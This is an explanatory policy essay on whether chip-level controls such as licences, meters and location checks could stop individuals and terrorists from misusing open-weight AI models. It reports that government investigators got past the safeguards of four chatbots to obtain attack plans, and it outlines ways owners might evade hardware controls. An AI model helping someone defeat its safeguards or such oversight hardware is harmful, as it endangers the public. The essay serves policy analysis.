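# Hardware controls on the misuse of AI by individuals and terrorists, and why they are hard to make effective

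## Whom a chip-level control would have to stop, and how chips can be controlled

A hardware-based control on artificial intelligence (AI) is a restriction or check enforced by a chip, by its firmware (the low-level software stored on a device that starts and manages it), or by the surrounding machine. Laws and ordinary software can also limit what people do with AI, but a person can break a law or delete a program. Supporters of hardware controls hope that a rule inside the processor is harder to escape, since every AI model needs a processor to run on. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the basic reason for working at this level is that a chip is a physical object that one party can keep from another, and a few companies dominate the supply of advanced ones, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms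 and send them around the world.

Most proposals for chip-level controls concern governments and large AI companies. It is a separate question whether the same methods could stop non-state actors, meaning individuals, criminal groups and terrorist organisations that act without a government's resources. In the Brookings Institution essay *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan argues that AI may now give small groups without expertise, or even single people, abilities that only states and sophisticated militaries used to have.

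### What terrorists and lone offenders have done with AI

In July 2025 Jonathan Hall, the British government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, still called the terrorist threat from generative AI "purely theoretical" unless more evidence of actual use appeared, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*. He expected any gains to be incremental and to help lone attackers more than organised groups.

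The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) describes a recent arrest in Montreal, where police allege that a teenager used AI in planning a school attack. Eleven plots is a small number, but the total number of attacks is also small. Europol's 2026 terrorism report, which World Border Security Congress' *When violence shapes identities in a larger pool of perpetrators* (2026) summarises, counted 45 attacks across ten EU states, of which attackers completed 22. Europol also describes lone actors and self-started cells who radicalise online and act without orders from any organisation. For these people, a chatbot might take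 the place of an experienced accomplice.

Organised groups use AI too. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she found both of its main factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and reviews after missions. Juelich (2026), *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates the practice to 2023 and describes fighters who asked the major AI systems how to operate captured weapons, make bombs more lethal and learn from failed attacks. "Trial and error can kill you," one former commander told her. "AI gives you accuracy." Some requests, such as how to jump a motorcycle over a trench, would have looked harmless on their own.

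Other analysts expect AI to have a smaller effect. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues from the history of terrorism and technology that terrorist groups keep to methods that work. They are usually short of money and skilled people, so a new type of bomb that fails to explode is a serious loss. Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of attacks in the past decade. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) therefore predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", making low-level attackers modestly more competent. AI cannot give them steady nerves or trusted accomplices. CSIS adds that even small gains matter where lone actors already pose a serious risk. It cites an Indian charge sheet which reportedly alleges that a man accused over a bombing in Delhi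 in November 2025 learned about rocket-making from YouTube and ChatGPT.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Juelich's evidence counts against the belief that jihadists adopt AI slowly, but it consists of recollections from former members of one movement, so it cannot show how common the practice is elsewhere. Her interviewees still describe improvements to familiar violence, made with tools anyone can buy, which is the pattern CSIS predicts. She also says that these cases have not reached the threshold of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks.

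A test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives some idea of the improvement. In spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They got round the safeguards on all four and had a usable plan for a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid from each in under twelve hours. The GAO said the details were "not novel", but that work that could have taken weeks or months took hours, according to a passage quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO ran too few trials for statistical significance and that its investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. The test is therefore better evidence of the time AI saves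 a competent planner than of what a novice could do with it.

The systems in the GAO test, and ChatGPT in the Delhi case, run on chips in a company's data centre. The company can refuse a request or close an account, as the GAO's investigators found before they worked around the restrictions. A control in the user's own chip has no effect on this kind of use, because that chip only displays the text. Such a control begins to matter when someone downloads an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make it up) anyone can copy, run and alter on their own machine. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on one sharing site, Hugging Face, in May 2026, and judged that the newest uploads were probably not far behind the large companies' products.

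### Training, inference and the intended targets

Training produces a model. Computers process enormous quantities of text and adjust the model's weights a little at a time until it predicts the text well. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, which doesn't change the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can therefore do inference without paying for the training.

Training a large language model takes far more computation than using it. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 2 × 10¹⁴ for an answer of a thousand tokens. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size takes as much computation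 as about 500 billion such answers. According to O'Gara and colleagues, developers at the frontier typically use more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip for training and running large models, and the computation in the largest training runs has more than quadrupled every year for a decade.

Given those figures, the designers focused on large developers and chip smuggling. A training run with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, and only a handful of organisations can afford one. The United States also limits exports of advanced AI chips, and smugglers have diverted many to countries under the limits. Governments therefore want to know how much computation a developer has used, how many chips it has linked together, and which country the chips are in. O'Gara and colleagues describe mechanisms for each purpose, along with operating licences, which are signed, expiring permissions that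 a chip needs to keep working. They argue for aiming at the frontier, since controlling a few large developers is more feasible and more desirable than controlling startups and academics. They do mention terrorists as one of the groups that location checks might keep from getting advanced chips.

Controls on large developers could still indirectly protect people from misuse by individuals. If a government can require safety tests before a company trains or publishes a dangerous model, a terrorist has no such model to download. But this protection lasts only while the weights stay private. After publication, users only need to run inference, which doesn't require a large cluster, and a meter designed to detect huge training runs would miss it.

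### How a chip enforces a rule

A familiar example is a phone that installs only the apps its maker has approved. The maker holds a private key, a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. When it approves an app, it uses the private key to compute a digital signature from the app's file. The phone uses the public key to check that signature against the file. The check fails if anyone has changed the file at all, and nobody without the private key can feasibly compute a valid signature for the changed file. The phone needs a true copy of the maker's public key and a checking program that the owner cannot replace, but it does not need any way to assess the app itself.

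An AI chip can work in the same way, with some additions:

1. During manufacture the maker fixes keys in the chip so that later software cannot rewrite them, for instance by burning tiny fuses. The maker's public key is there for checking signatures. A private key unique to that chip is there for making them, and must never leave it. The keys and the circuit that uses them are the chip's root of trust, because every other protection depends on them.
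2. At start-up the circuit checks the signature on the firmware before running it. If the check fails, the chip stops or runs with reduced functions. The approved firmware then checks the next layer of software. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. As the software loads, the chip computes a short fingerprint of it. A distant party who wants to know what the chip is running sends it a random number. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number together with its private key, and the distant party checks the result with the matching public key. The random number prevents the owner from sending an old report again. This is remote attestation.
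4. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor, keeps code and data secret even from the machine's owner. A meter that counts the chip's operations could run there, out of the owner's reach. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt data passing between it and the rest of the computer.

Some proposals would need little new hardware. O'Gara and colleagues note that designers may be able to build on secure boot and trusted execution environments by changing only firmware or drivers.

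Attestation prevents misuse only if someone refuses access when the report is bad or missing. A banking app may not open on an altered phone, for example, because the bank's server requires signed evidence of the phone's software before giving the customer access to the account. A cloud company could apply a similar check to a rented AI chip. But a person who runs a downloaded model on a home computer doesn't depend on a remote service and can disconnect the machine. For that person, the chip itself has to enforce the rule, either through a fixed limit in approved firmware or through a licence that expires unless the owner obtains a new one.

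### Coverage, recognition and tamper resistance

The phone also shows how such a control can fail. A person who wants an unapproved app may buy a different phone. They may plan a crime in a messaging app that the maker has already approved, since the signature certifies only the software, not the messages sent with it. Or they may jailbreak the phone, which means breaking its protections. These failures correspond to three conditions for controls on AI chips.

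Coverage means that the chip a person uses carries the control. O'Gara and colleagues see it as an advantage that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, because rules for so few chips would affect hardly anyone else. But such narrow rules make it harder to stop individuals, because consumer chips (graphics cards and laptop processors sold to the public) can also run AI models and would not be covered.

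Recognition means telling harmful use from harmless use. Chips and network equipment can measure how many processors are working together, how steadily, and in what pattern they exchange data, and a classifier can often use these measurements to identify a large training run. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an evader could add irrelevant computation or split the work between several sites. When one person runs inference, the chip multiplies large tables of numbers, and the multiplications look much the same whether the answer concerns repairing a motorcycle or using one in an attack. Even a person reading the full text might have allowed Boko Haram's question about trenches.

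Tamper resistance means that the owner cannot defeat the control. Tamper-evident devices show afterwards that someone has opened or altered them, while tamper-proof devices prevent this or destroy themselves. Evidence of tampering is useful when an inspector visits a data centre, but no one inspects the chips that individuals keep at home.

A control has to meet all three conditions in the same case, which a little arithmetic makes plain. The chance of stopping a given person is

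P(stopped) = P(covered) × P(recognised, if covered) × P(not defeated, if covered and recognised).

If coverage, recognition and tamper resistance are each 90 percent, their product is about 73 percent. If coverage drops to 10 percent and the other two stay at 90, the product is about 8 percent. Perfecting the other two would raise it only to 10 percent, because the product can never exceed its smallest factor. The formula also overstates the control's effectiveness if coverage is measured as the share of all chips that have the control. A control on 95 percent of chips covers fewer than 95 percent of attackers, because an attacker who knows about it can look for one of the remaining 5 percent.

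### An individual compared with a state

Individuals are much easier to stop than governments because they have fewer resources. A government can pay a laboratory to open a chip and read its keys, and O'Gara and colleagues think that protections may have to withstand such attackers. CSIS notes that terrorist groups seldom include elite scientists or engineers, and that long experiments expose them to surveillance. Moderately strong protections could therefore stop many people, even if a professional could defeat them. They would stop fewer if a skilled person published a working method, since terrorists have usually been better at adopting other people's techniques than at inventing their own.

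The number of chips matters more, and individuals have the advantage because they need fewer. Suppose that defeating a control costs $5,000 per chip. A developer that needs 100,000 chips for a secret training run would have to spend $500 million and keep all the technicians quiet, while a person who needs one chip would spend $5,000. A cost per chip that would deter a country may barely inconvenience a criminal with money.

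Deterrence also works differently for individuals and terrorists. A state or a large company that evades a control risks sanctions, lost chip supplies and public exposure. It may also have reasons to comply, because a firm that can prove where its chips are might be allowed to buy more of them. A terrorist is not applying for an export licence and has no reason to prove anything to a regulator. Criminal penalties still apply, but a person preparing a murder has already accepted the risk of worse ones, and some attackers expect to die. Police would also have to find the machine. Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan in the Brookings collection, points out that computers lack the large and distinctive physical footprint that makes arms control easier for other weapons, and a single desktop computer has hardly any footprint.

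## How little computing power a malicious individual needs

A control on large computing clusters would also stop individuals if useful models could run only on such clusters. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of the American research organisation RAND estimated the computing power that one person would need to run four kinds of online campaign with open-weight models, and compared it with hardware on general sale. He concluded that consumer hardware could easily support nearly all of the campaigns.

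### Four campaigns on one chip

Puri collected test results for more than 5,000 open language models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face and averaged each model's scores on six tests, which cover mathematics, science questions, reasoning and the ability to follow instructions. For a given score and date, he took the models that had beaten the score and found the size below which the smallest quarter of them fell. That size dropped about tenfold in a year for a score of 35 percent, which was middling, since the best model on the leaderboard had 52 percent. It also dropped for the other scores he tracked, which ranged from 30 to 50 percent.

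The computation a disinformation campaign needs depends on how many posts it has, so he based the scale of each campaign on real cases.

| Campaign | Real case | Work simulated | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on the Brexit referendum | 50,000–100,000 posts | 15–30 days |
| Phishing | Fraudulent emails that cost the network company Ubiquiti over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails and two images | 15–30 days |
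| Voice cloning | Phone fraud in which the caller imitates someone the victim knows | One exchange in a live call | 1–2 seconds |
| Deepfakes | DeepNude, a 2019 program whose fake nude images criminals used for extortion | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |

Puri split each campaign into steps that a model can do, such as writing a post, drawing an image or turning text into speech. He ran popular open models for each step on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and recorded how many operations the chip performed and how much data it moved to and from memory. Adding up the steps gives the total work, and dividing by the time available gives the speed that the attacker's chip must reach:

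speed needed = total work in all steps ÷ time available

Some quantities in the real cases are unknown, such as the length of a post or the size of the model. Puri drew these at random from plausible ranges, repeated the calculation many times (a Monte Carlo simulation) and kept the middle 95 percent of the results. He then multiplied the upper limit by ten to allow for work he had left out, such as researching a victim online, and divided the lower limit by ten to allow for more efficient software.

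The rule of thumb of two operations per weight for each token gives a rough check on the disinformation case. At the top of Puri's ranges, a model with 30 billion weights writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each:

100,000 × 100 × 2 × 30 billion = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

That is about 170 million times less than the 10²⁶ operations at which the 2023 executive order required developers to report a training run. Spread over 15 days, it comes to about 460 billion operations per second. A V100 can reach about 14 trillion, so the campaign would use roughly 3 percent of one chip's capacity, or about a third with Puri's tenfold allowance.

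His own results support this. For every campaign, a single V100 has enough speed and memory bandwidth for most of the estimated range, as does an M2 Ultra, a chip that Apple sells in desktop computers. US export controls apply to neither chip. Ten V100s exceed the upper estimate for all the campaigns, and Puri found that ten would cost a few thousand dollars on eBay. Most proposals for hardware controls target data-centre chips like the V100, but Nvidia sold the V100 without these controls. A rule for new chips would not change the ones already on the second-hand market.

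### What the simulation assumes

Puri measured what it costs to produce the material but did not test whether it would work. He says it is not yet proven that models with fewer than 30 billion weights, the only ones he considered, could carry out these campaigns successfully, but he offers some evidence that they could. In an experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, open models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models. In other experiments he cites, people recognised fake images and synthetic speech from small models only about 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. His evidence on phishing emails is weaker because it comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model. He argues that small open models have since passed Claude 3.5 on a leaderboard of users' preferences, but that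 leaderboard does not measure how well a model can deceive an employee.

The real cases also give better evidence of a campaign's size than of its effect. Puri writes that the Brexit accounts are thought to have influenced the referendum, but a count of posts cannot show how many votes the accounts changed.

Puri also admits that developers may tune models to do well on well-known tests, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more useful model. His test data are also old. The study appeared in January 2026, but he consulted his web sources in May 2025, and the two text models he profiled, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral 7B, date from 2023. This matters little for the computing estimates, because the computation per token depends on a model's size, not its age. Models of the same size have improved since, which strengthens his case. But many newer models write out long private reasoning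 before they answer. A 75-token post with a thousand tokens of reasoning takes about fourteen times as much computation as the post alone, which is more than Puri's tenfold margin, though a short post hardly needs that much reasoning.

The evidence also has a gap on terrorism, because all four campaigns are fraud, extortion or propaganda, which depend on volume. A person planning an attack needs far less text, but it must be much better. If that person asked a hundred questions a day and got a thousand tokens in reply to each, a home computer writing 20 tokens per second would produce the day's answers in under an hour and a half. Speed is therefore not an obstacle, but the quality of the answers may be, and that depends on how large and how recent a model the computer can run.

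### Why a lower threshold would not separate harmful use

A limit on computation strict enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also stop much legitimate research and business. Puri compared the campaigns with five common jobs: recognising objects for a self-driving car, predicting the structures of 559 proteins, transcribing a day's calls in a call centre, filtering a company's email for phishing, and training a system that recommends advertisements. He reports that each job needs more computation than any of the campaigns.

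His own figures do not quite support the claim about every job. By the rule of thumb, the smallest version of the Brexit campaign, with 50,000 posts of 50 tokens from a model with 2 billion weights, takes about 10,000 trillion operations, and the largest takes 600,000 trillion. Puri's appendix gives 10 to 100 trillion for the call centre and 100 to 1,000 trillion for the email filter, both less than the smallest campaign needs. The car takes 10,000 to 100,000 trillion, the proteins 100,000 to a million trillion, and the advertising system at least a million trillion.

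Even after this correction, a limit low enough to stop every version of the campaign would also stop the car, the protein research and the advertising system. Games would be a problem too, because a top gaming card can perform about 100 trillion operations per second. At full load, it could perform as many operations as the largest version of the campaign in under two hours. A chip that only counts operations could not distinguish the campaign from an evening of gaming.

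Leading supporters of controls on computing power accept much of this. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues think such controls suit risks from a small number of models with enormous computing needs. They expect that some dangerous capabilities, for instance in specialised biological models, may need little computing power. They concede that controls could not reliably cover the hardware needed to create such models or run a few copies of them, and say these models call for other policies.

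### What fits in a home computer

To run at full speed, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chip that runs it. The memory needed is simple to work out:

gigabytes of memory = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, a model with 30 billion weights takes 60 gigabytes (GB) of memory. No gaming card has that much, and Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card, has 32 GB. Users can shrink the model by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The same model takes 30 GB at 8 bits and 15 GB at 4 bits. The rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, but the 4-bit version leaves more than half of the card's memory free.

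In his comparison, Puri profiled the models at 16 bits and checked whether the chips were fast enough, but not whether they had enough memory. Nvidia sold the V100 with 16 or 32 GB, so the largest models in his range would not fit on one V100 unless the user quantized them. The M2 Ultra, which comes with up to 192 GB, can hold them without quantization.

Memory also limits speed. To write one token, a typical model has to read all of its weights from memory once, so

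tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

where bandwidth is the amount of data that the chip can read per second. A model of 15 GB on a card that reads 1,800 GB per second could write at most 120 tokens per second. At 16 bits the limit would be 30, even if the card had room for the model. Quantization therefore makes a model faster as well as smaller. The limit applies to one conversation at a time. A user who wants thousands of separate posts can have the chip work on many at once, so that each pass through the weights yields a token for every post.

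Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* gives measured speeds for Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. By the formula, it should take 13.5 GB at 4 bits, but it takes about 17 GB because 4-bit formats keep some of the weights at higher precision. On a card with a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second, the ceiling is about 106 tokens per second, but the testers got 20 with one program and almost three times that with another. Even at 20 tokens per second, one card could write 65,000 posts of 75 tokens in under three days, well within the two weeks of the Brexit campaign.

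The same test showed limits that the formula leaves out, because the text a model is processing also takes up memory. With the faster of these two programs, a single RTX 5090 had room for about 38,000 tokens, although the model can handle 262,000. Running the full length at a good speed took two cards, in a machine that would cost more than $13,000. That price would rule out some lone offenders, but not a criminal group with money.

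Laptops can run useful models too. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) reports one developer's test of three sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on a MacBook with 36 GB of memory, using 138 checks. The models did well at routine jobs such as writing short functions and pulling facts out of sentences, but made mistakes on precise work. On the 87 checks that all three completed, the largest model passed 84 and the smallest 80, both with reasoning switched off. The test covered everyday office and programming tasks, so it provides little evidence about harmful ones. It suggests that, for simple work, a machine's memory now matters less than the formula implies.

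### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Puri's data end in 2025, and the best models have improved greatly since. How much of that improvement an individual can use depends on how soon it reaches models that anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay for general ability. He found when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the delay was 177 days.

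The delay is longer for attacks on computer systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For general ability, the average delay was four months as of May 2026, according to *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, the research group Barry works with. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Barry's measurement, so the gap may have changed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), based on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, puts two recent open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. One of the two was GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest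 cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Some of these figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests posted on the forum LessWrong, found a delay of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without making it more useful. Raschka points out that the figures may also be wrong because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

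These delays concern the best open-weight models, and few people own a machine that can run them. Kimi K3, released earlier in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives its size as about 1.56 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 49 RTX 5090 graphics cards. The article covers a report by the non-profit Mozilla, which lists 64 or more data-centre chips for running the model.

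A home user can run only smaller models, which are further behind the best. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that anyone with one top gaming card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the delay in real use might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Mozilla's newer figures, from September 2026, give the gap in index points instead of months. The best open model of any size was two or three points behind the closed leaders. The best that fits on one server was 10 points behind the top, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points behind, with a score of 40. That chip may well be a data-centre chip with several times the memory of a gaming card, in which case a home user would be even further behind.

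In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got usable attack plans from four commercial chatbots. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, models running on a single gaming card would match those chatbots on general tests between autumn 2026 and spring 2027, or later if the delay is longer than estimated.

A person who wants to use the largest open models will usually rent data-centre chips or pay a company to run the model, which is cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack, in which the model could process up to 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Either way, a company owns the chips and can refuse the customer, as it can with a chatbot, but no company can refuse a person who runs a model on their own gaming card.

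The owner's choice of model does not reliably prevent misuse either, because anyone who has the weights of an open model can remove its safeguards.

### Whether defenders can use the delay

Many analysts accept that capabilities spread to individuals but doubt that this increases harm. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) uses Pilz, Heim and Brown's term "access effect" for this spread. As computing becomes cheaper and models more efficient, more people can reach a given capability, and some of them are malicious. But the same improvements also let those with the most computing power build more capable models. Governments and large companies would therefore have each dangerous capability before criminals do, and could use the time to prepare. On this view, a lead of six months is useful even though criminals eventually get the same capability.

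The best evidence for the argument comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software by itself. The company gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that about five months later GLM-5.3 offered similarly strong capabilities to everyone. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, but AISI also describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models.

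However, finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the repair. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) examined this delay in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes the code of security repairs to its Firefox web browser before it sends out the updated browser. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from the published repairs and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Software makers can shorten the delay by shipping repairs faster, so the finding does not refute the case for defence, but it means that defenders benefit from a lead in AI models only if they act on it quickly. Puri adds that many firms lack the money and skilled staff to put defences in place at all.

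He also answers the objection that limits on computing power would at least keep attacks small. He agrees that more computing power makes drone swarms and mass surveillance worse, but argues that other attacks can do great damage at a modest size. His main example is an attacker who uses AI to design a deadly pathogen, and who might need very little computing power to do it. Public institutions might have far more, but Puri suspects that it is much easier to design and release a biological weapon than to make a vaccine and get it to a whole population. Unlike a software repair, which a company can send to millions of machines overnight, a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it.

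Puri offers this as a possibility and gives no evidence that an individual could do it with a small model. He also points out that even if a model produced the molecular structure of a virus, the attacker would still need a laboratory to make it.

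## Chips that need a licence or must prove where they are

Operating licences and location checks have come closer to practical use than other controls on AI chips. Location checks let a distant party estimate how far away a chip is. Both controls mainly target smugglers, as does a bill that Congress may soon vote on. But people who misuse AI, unlike smugglers, may own or rent their chips legally.

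### How an operating licence works

Two American research organisations published similar designs in January 2024. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND called theirs offline licensing. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the licence is a small signed file that permits a set amount of computation. A meter counts how much the chip has done, and a throttle slows or stops the chip once it has used up the allowance.

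The other design appears in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Each data-centre AI chip would have a security module, a protected circuit that blocks the chip unless its firmware is genuine and up to date. The module would also check for a licence where the rules require one. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licences, as software companies do. *Secure, Governable Chips* treats licensing mainly as a way to deal with owners who got their chips in breach of export rules or who refuse a legally required inspection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) has a more ambitious version, in which a central authority could halt large AI projects by refusing to renew licences.

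O'Gara and colleagues follow a detailed design by the researcher James Petrie, which works like this:

1. During manufacture, the maker stores the issuer's public key and a unique device number in memory that the owner cannot change.
2. The issuer decides whether the owner should go on using the chip. If so, it writes a file containing the device number, a serial number and an amount of computation, and signs the file with its private key.
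3. The chip checks the signature, so the owner cannot forge a licence. It compares the device number, so a licence for one chip does not work on another. It also rejects old serial numbers, so the owner cannot use a licence twice.
4. The meter counts down while the chip works. It could count arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, electricity or clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work. Petrie prefers clock cycles, which are easy to track and harder to tamper with.
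5. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced speed until it receives a new licence.

The scheme is "offline" because the chip does not need a permanent internet connection. The owner can fetch the file on another computer and carry it over on a memory stick. The permission expires on its own, so there is no switch-off signal for the owner to block by unplugging the network cable.

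Parts of this already exist. Intel sells some processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, and current AI chips measure many of the quantities a meter would need. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), also by Petrie, estimates that a firmware update could add a simple licence to existing chips with common security features within a year. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a version that could resist tampering by hostile owners. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) adds another four years before enough chips would have it, and classes on-chip meters as still needing research.

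### What an allowance permits

A licence that limits the amount of computation constrains a large developer far more than an individual. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so it could run the largest version of Puri's Brexit campaign, which takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, in about ten minutes. A licence that let one chip run for a single day would allow enough computation for about 144 such campaigns.

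Slowing the chip down may not be enough either. To stop an individual, an expired licence has to stop the chip almost completely. Suppose an H100 without a licence runs at 1 percent of its full speed. A developer with 100,000 such chips would need a hundred times as long for a training run. But one chip could still perform 10 trillion operations per second, not far below the V100 in Puri's study, and could finish the Brexit campaign in about 17 hours. If the throttle slowed the memory to 1 percent as well, a 15 GB model would write each post at only about two tokens per second, though the chip could work on many posts at once.

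Licences also don't distinguish between uses of a chip. The issuer decides at each renewal whether to license the holder, and between renewals every computation uses up the allowance in the same way, whatever its purpose. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises existing proposals because they mostly switch a whole chip on or off and focus on people who should not have the chip at all.

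### Thousands of switches on one chip

If a single circuit checks the licence, an attacker has to defeat only that circuit. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of separate checking circuits, called security blocks, into each new AI chip. Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

When a block needs permission, it generates a random number, which the owner passes to the issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that number and sends it back. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, and the chip's results become useless. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that someone has unplugged needs a new licence before it can do anything.

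The circuit that checks a signature takes up most of a block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates, at four transistors each, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 transistors:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.5 percent

The random numbers keep owners from saving up old licences. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each and every block needed two licences a day, the issuer would sign about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences in five years. The random numbers have 128 bits, so the chance that a new one matches any of the old ones is about 1 in 10²⁵. Each block stores only the issuer's public key, so an attacker who opens the chip finds no secret to copy. To defeat the control physically, the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

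Lawful owners would depend on the licence issuer. If every copy of the issuer's private key were lost, all the chips would stop for good, and anyone who stole the key could unlock them all. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to sign each licence together, using different keys for different batches of chips, and issuing licences that last for days so that a network failure does not stop a data centre.

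The main attacker Petrie considers is a non-state group running a secret project with a billion dollars and expert engineers. His goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The design could meet that goal even if attackers unlocked a few hundred chips, but a terrorist might need only one chip. An ordinary criminal has far less money than Petrie's attacker, though, so these switches would probably be strong enough against most individuals. Petrie leaves open who should decide which owners get a licence.

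### Finding a chip by signal delay

Location verification depends on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, as explained by the researcher Erich Grunewald. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply, as in remote attestation, and the server measures how long the reply took. The signal had to travel there and back in that time, so

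distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, this gives

300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, so a signal that travelled entirely by fibre came from at most 1,000 km away. A regulator can rely on this smaller limit only if the owner has no faster route, such as a satellite or microwave link. The chip is usually much nearer than either limit, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign.

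Suppose an exporter says a chip is in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets its reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 1,500 km of Singapore, which rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, and the mainland beyond it. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit rises to 4,500 km, which includes much of China. Replies to several servers narrow the area, because the chip must be within the limit for each one.

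An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a slow reply as suspicious, since it cannot rule out that the chip is in a forbidden country. Cheating becomes easier if the regulator uses typical internet delays to estimate a more exact position, because an owner who rents a private cable may be able to reply faster than a typical connection would allow, making the chip seem closer than it is. Owners could also extract a chip's private key and let another device answer in its place, unless the chip protects the key well enough.

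CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) cites an estimate that a software-only version of the method would cost less than $1 million to develop, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s. The method reveals little about lawful users. A circle with a radius of 1,500 km can show that a chip is not in China, but it covers about seven million square kilometres, too large an area to locate a person.

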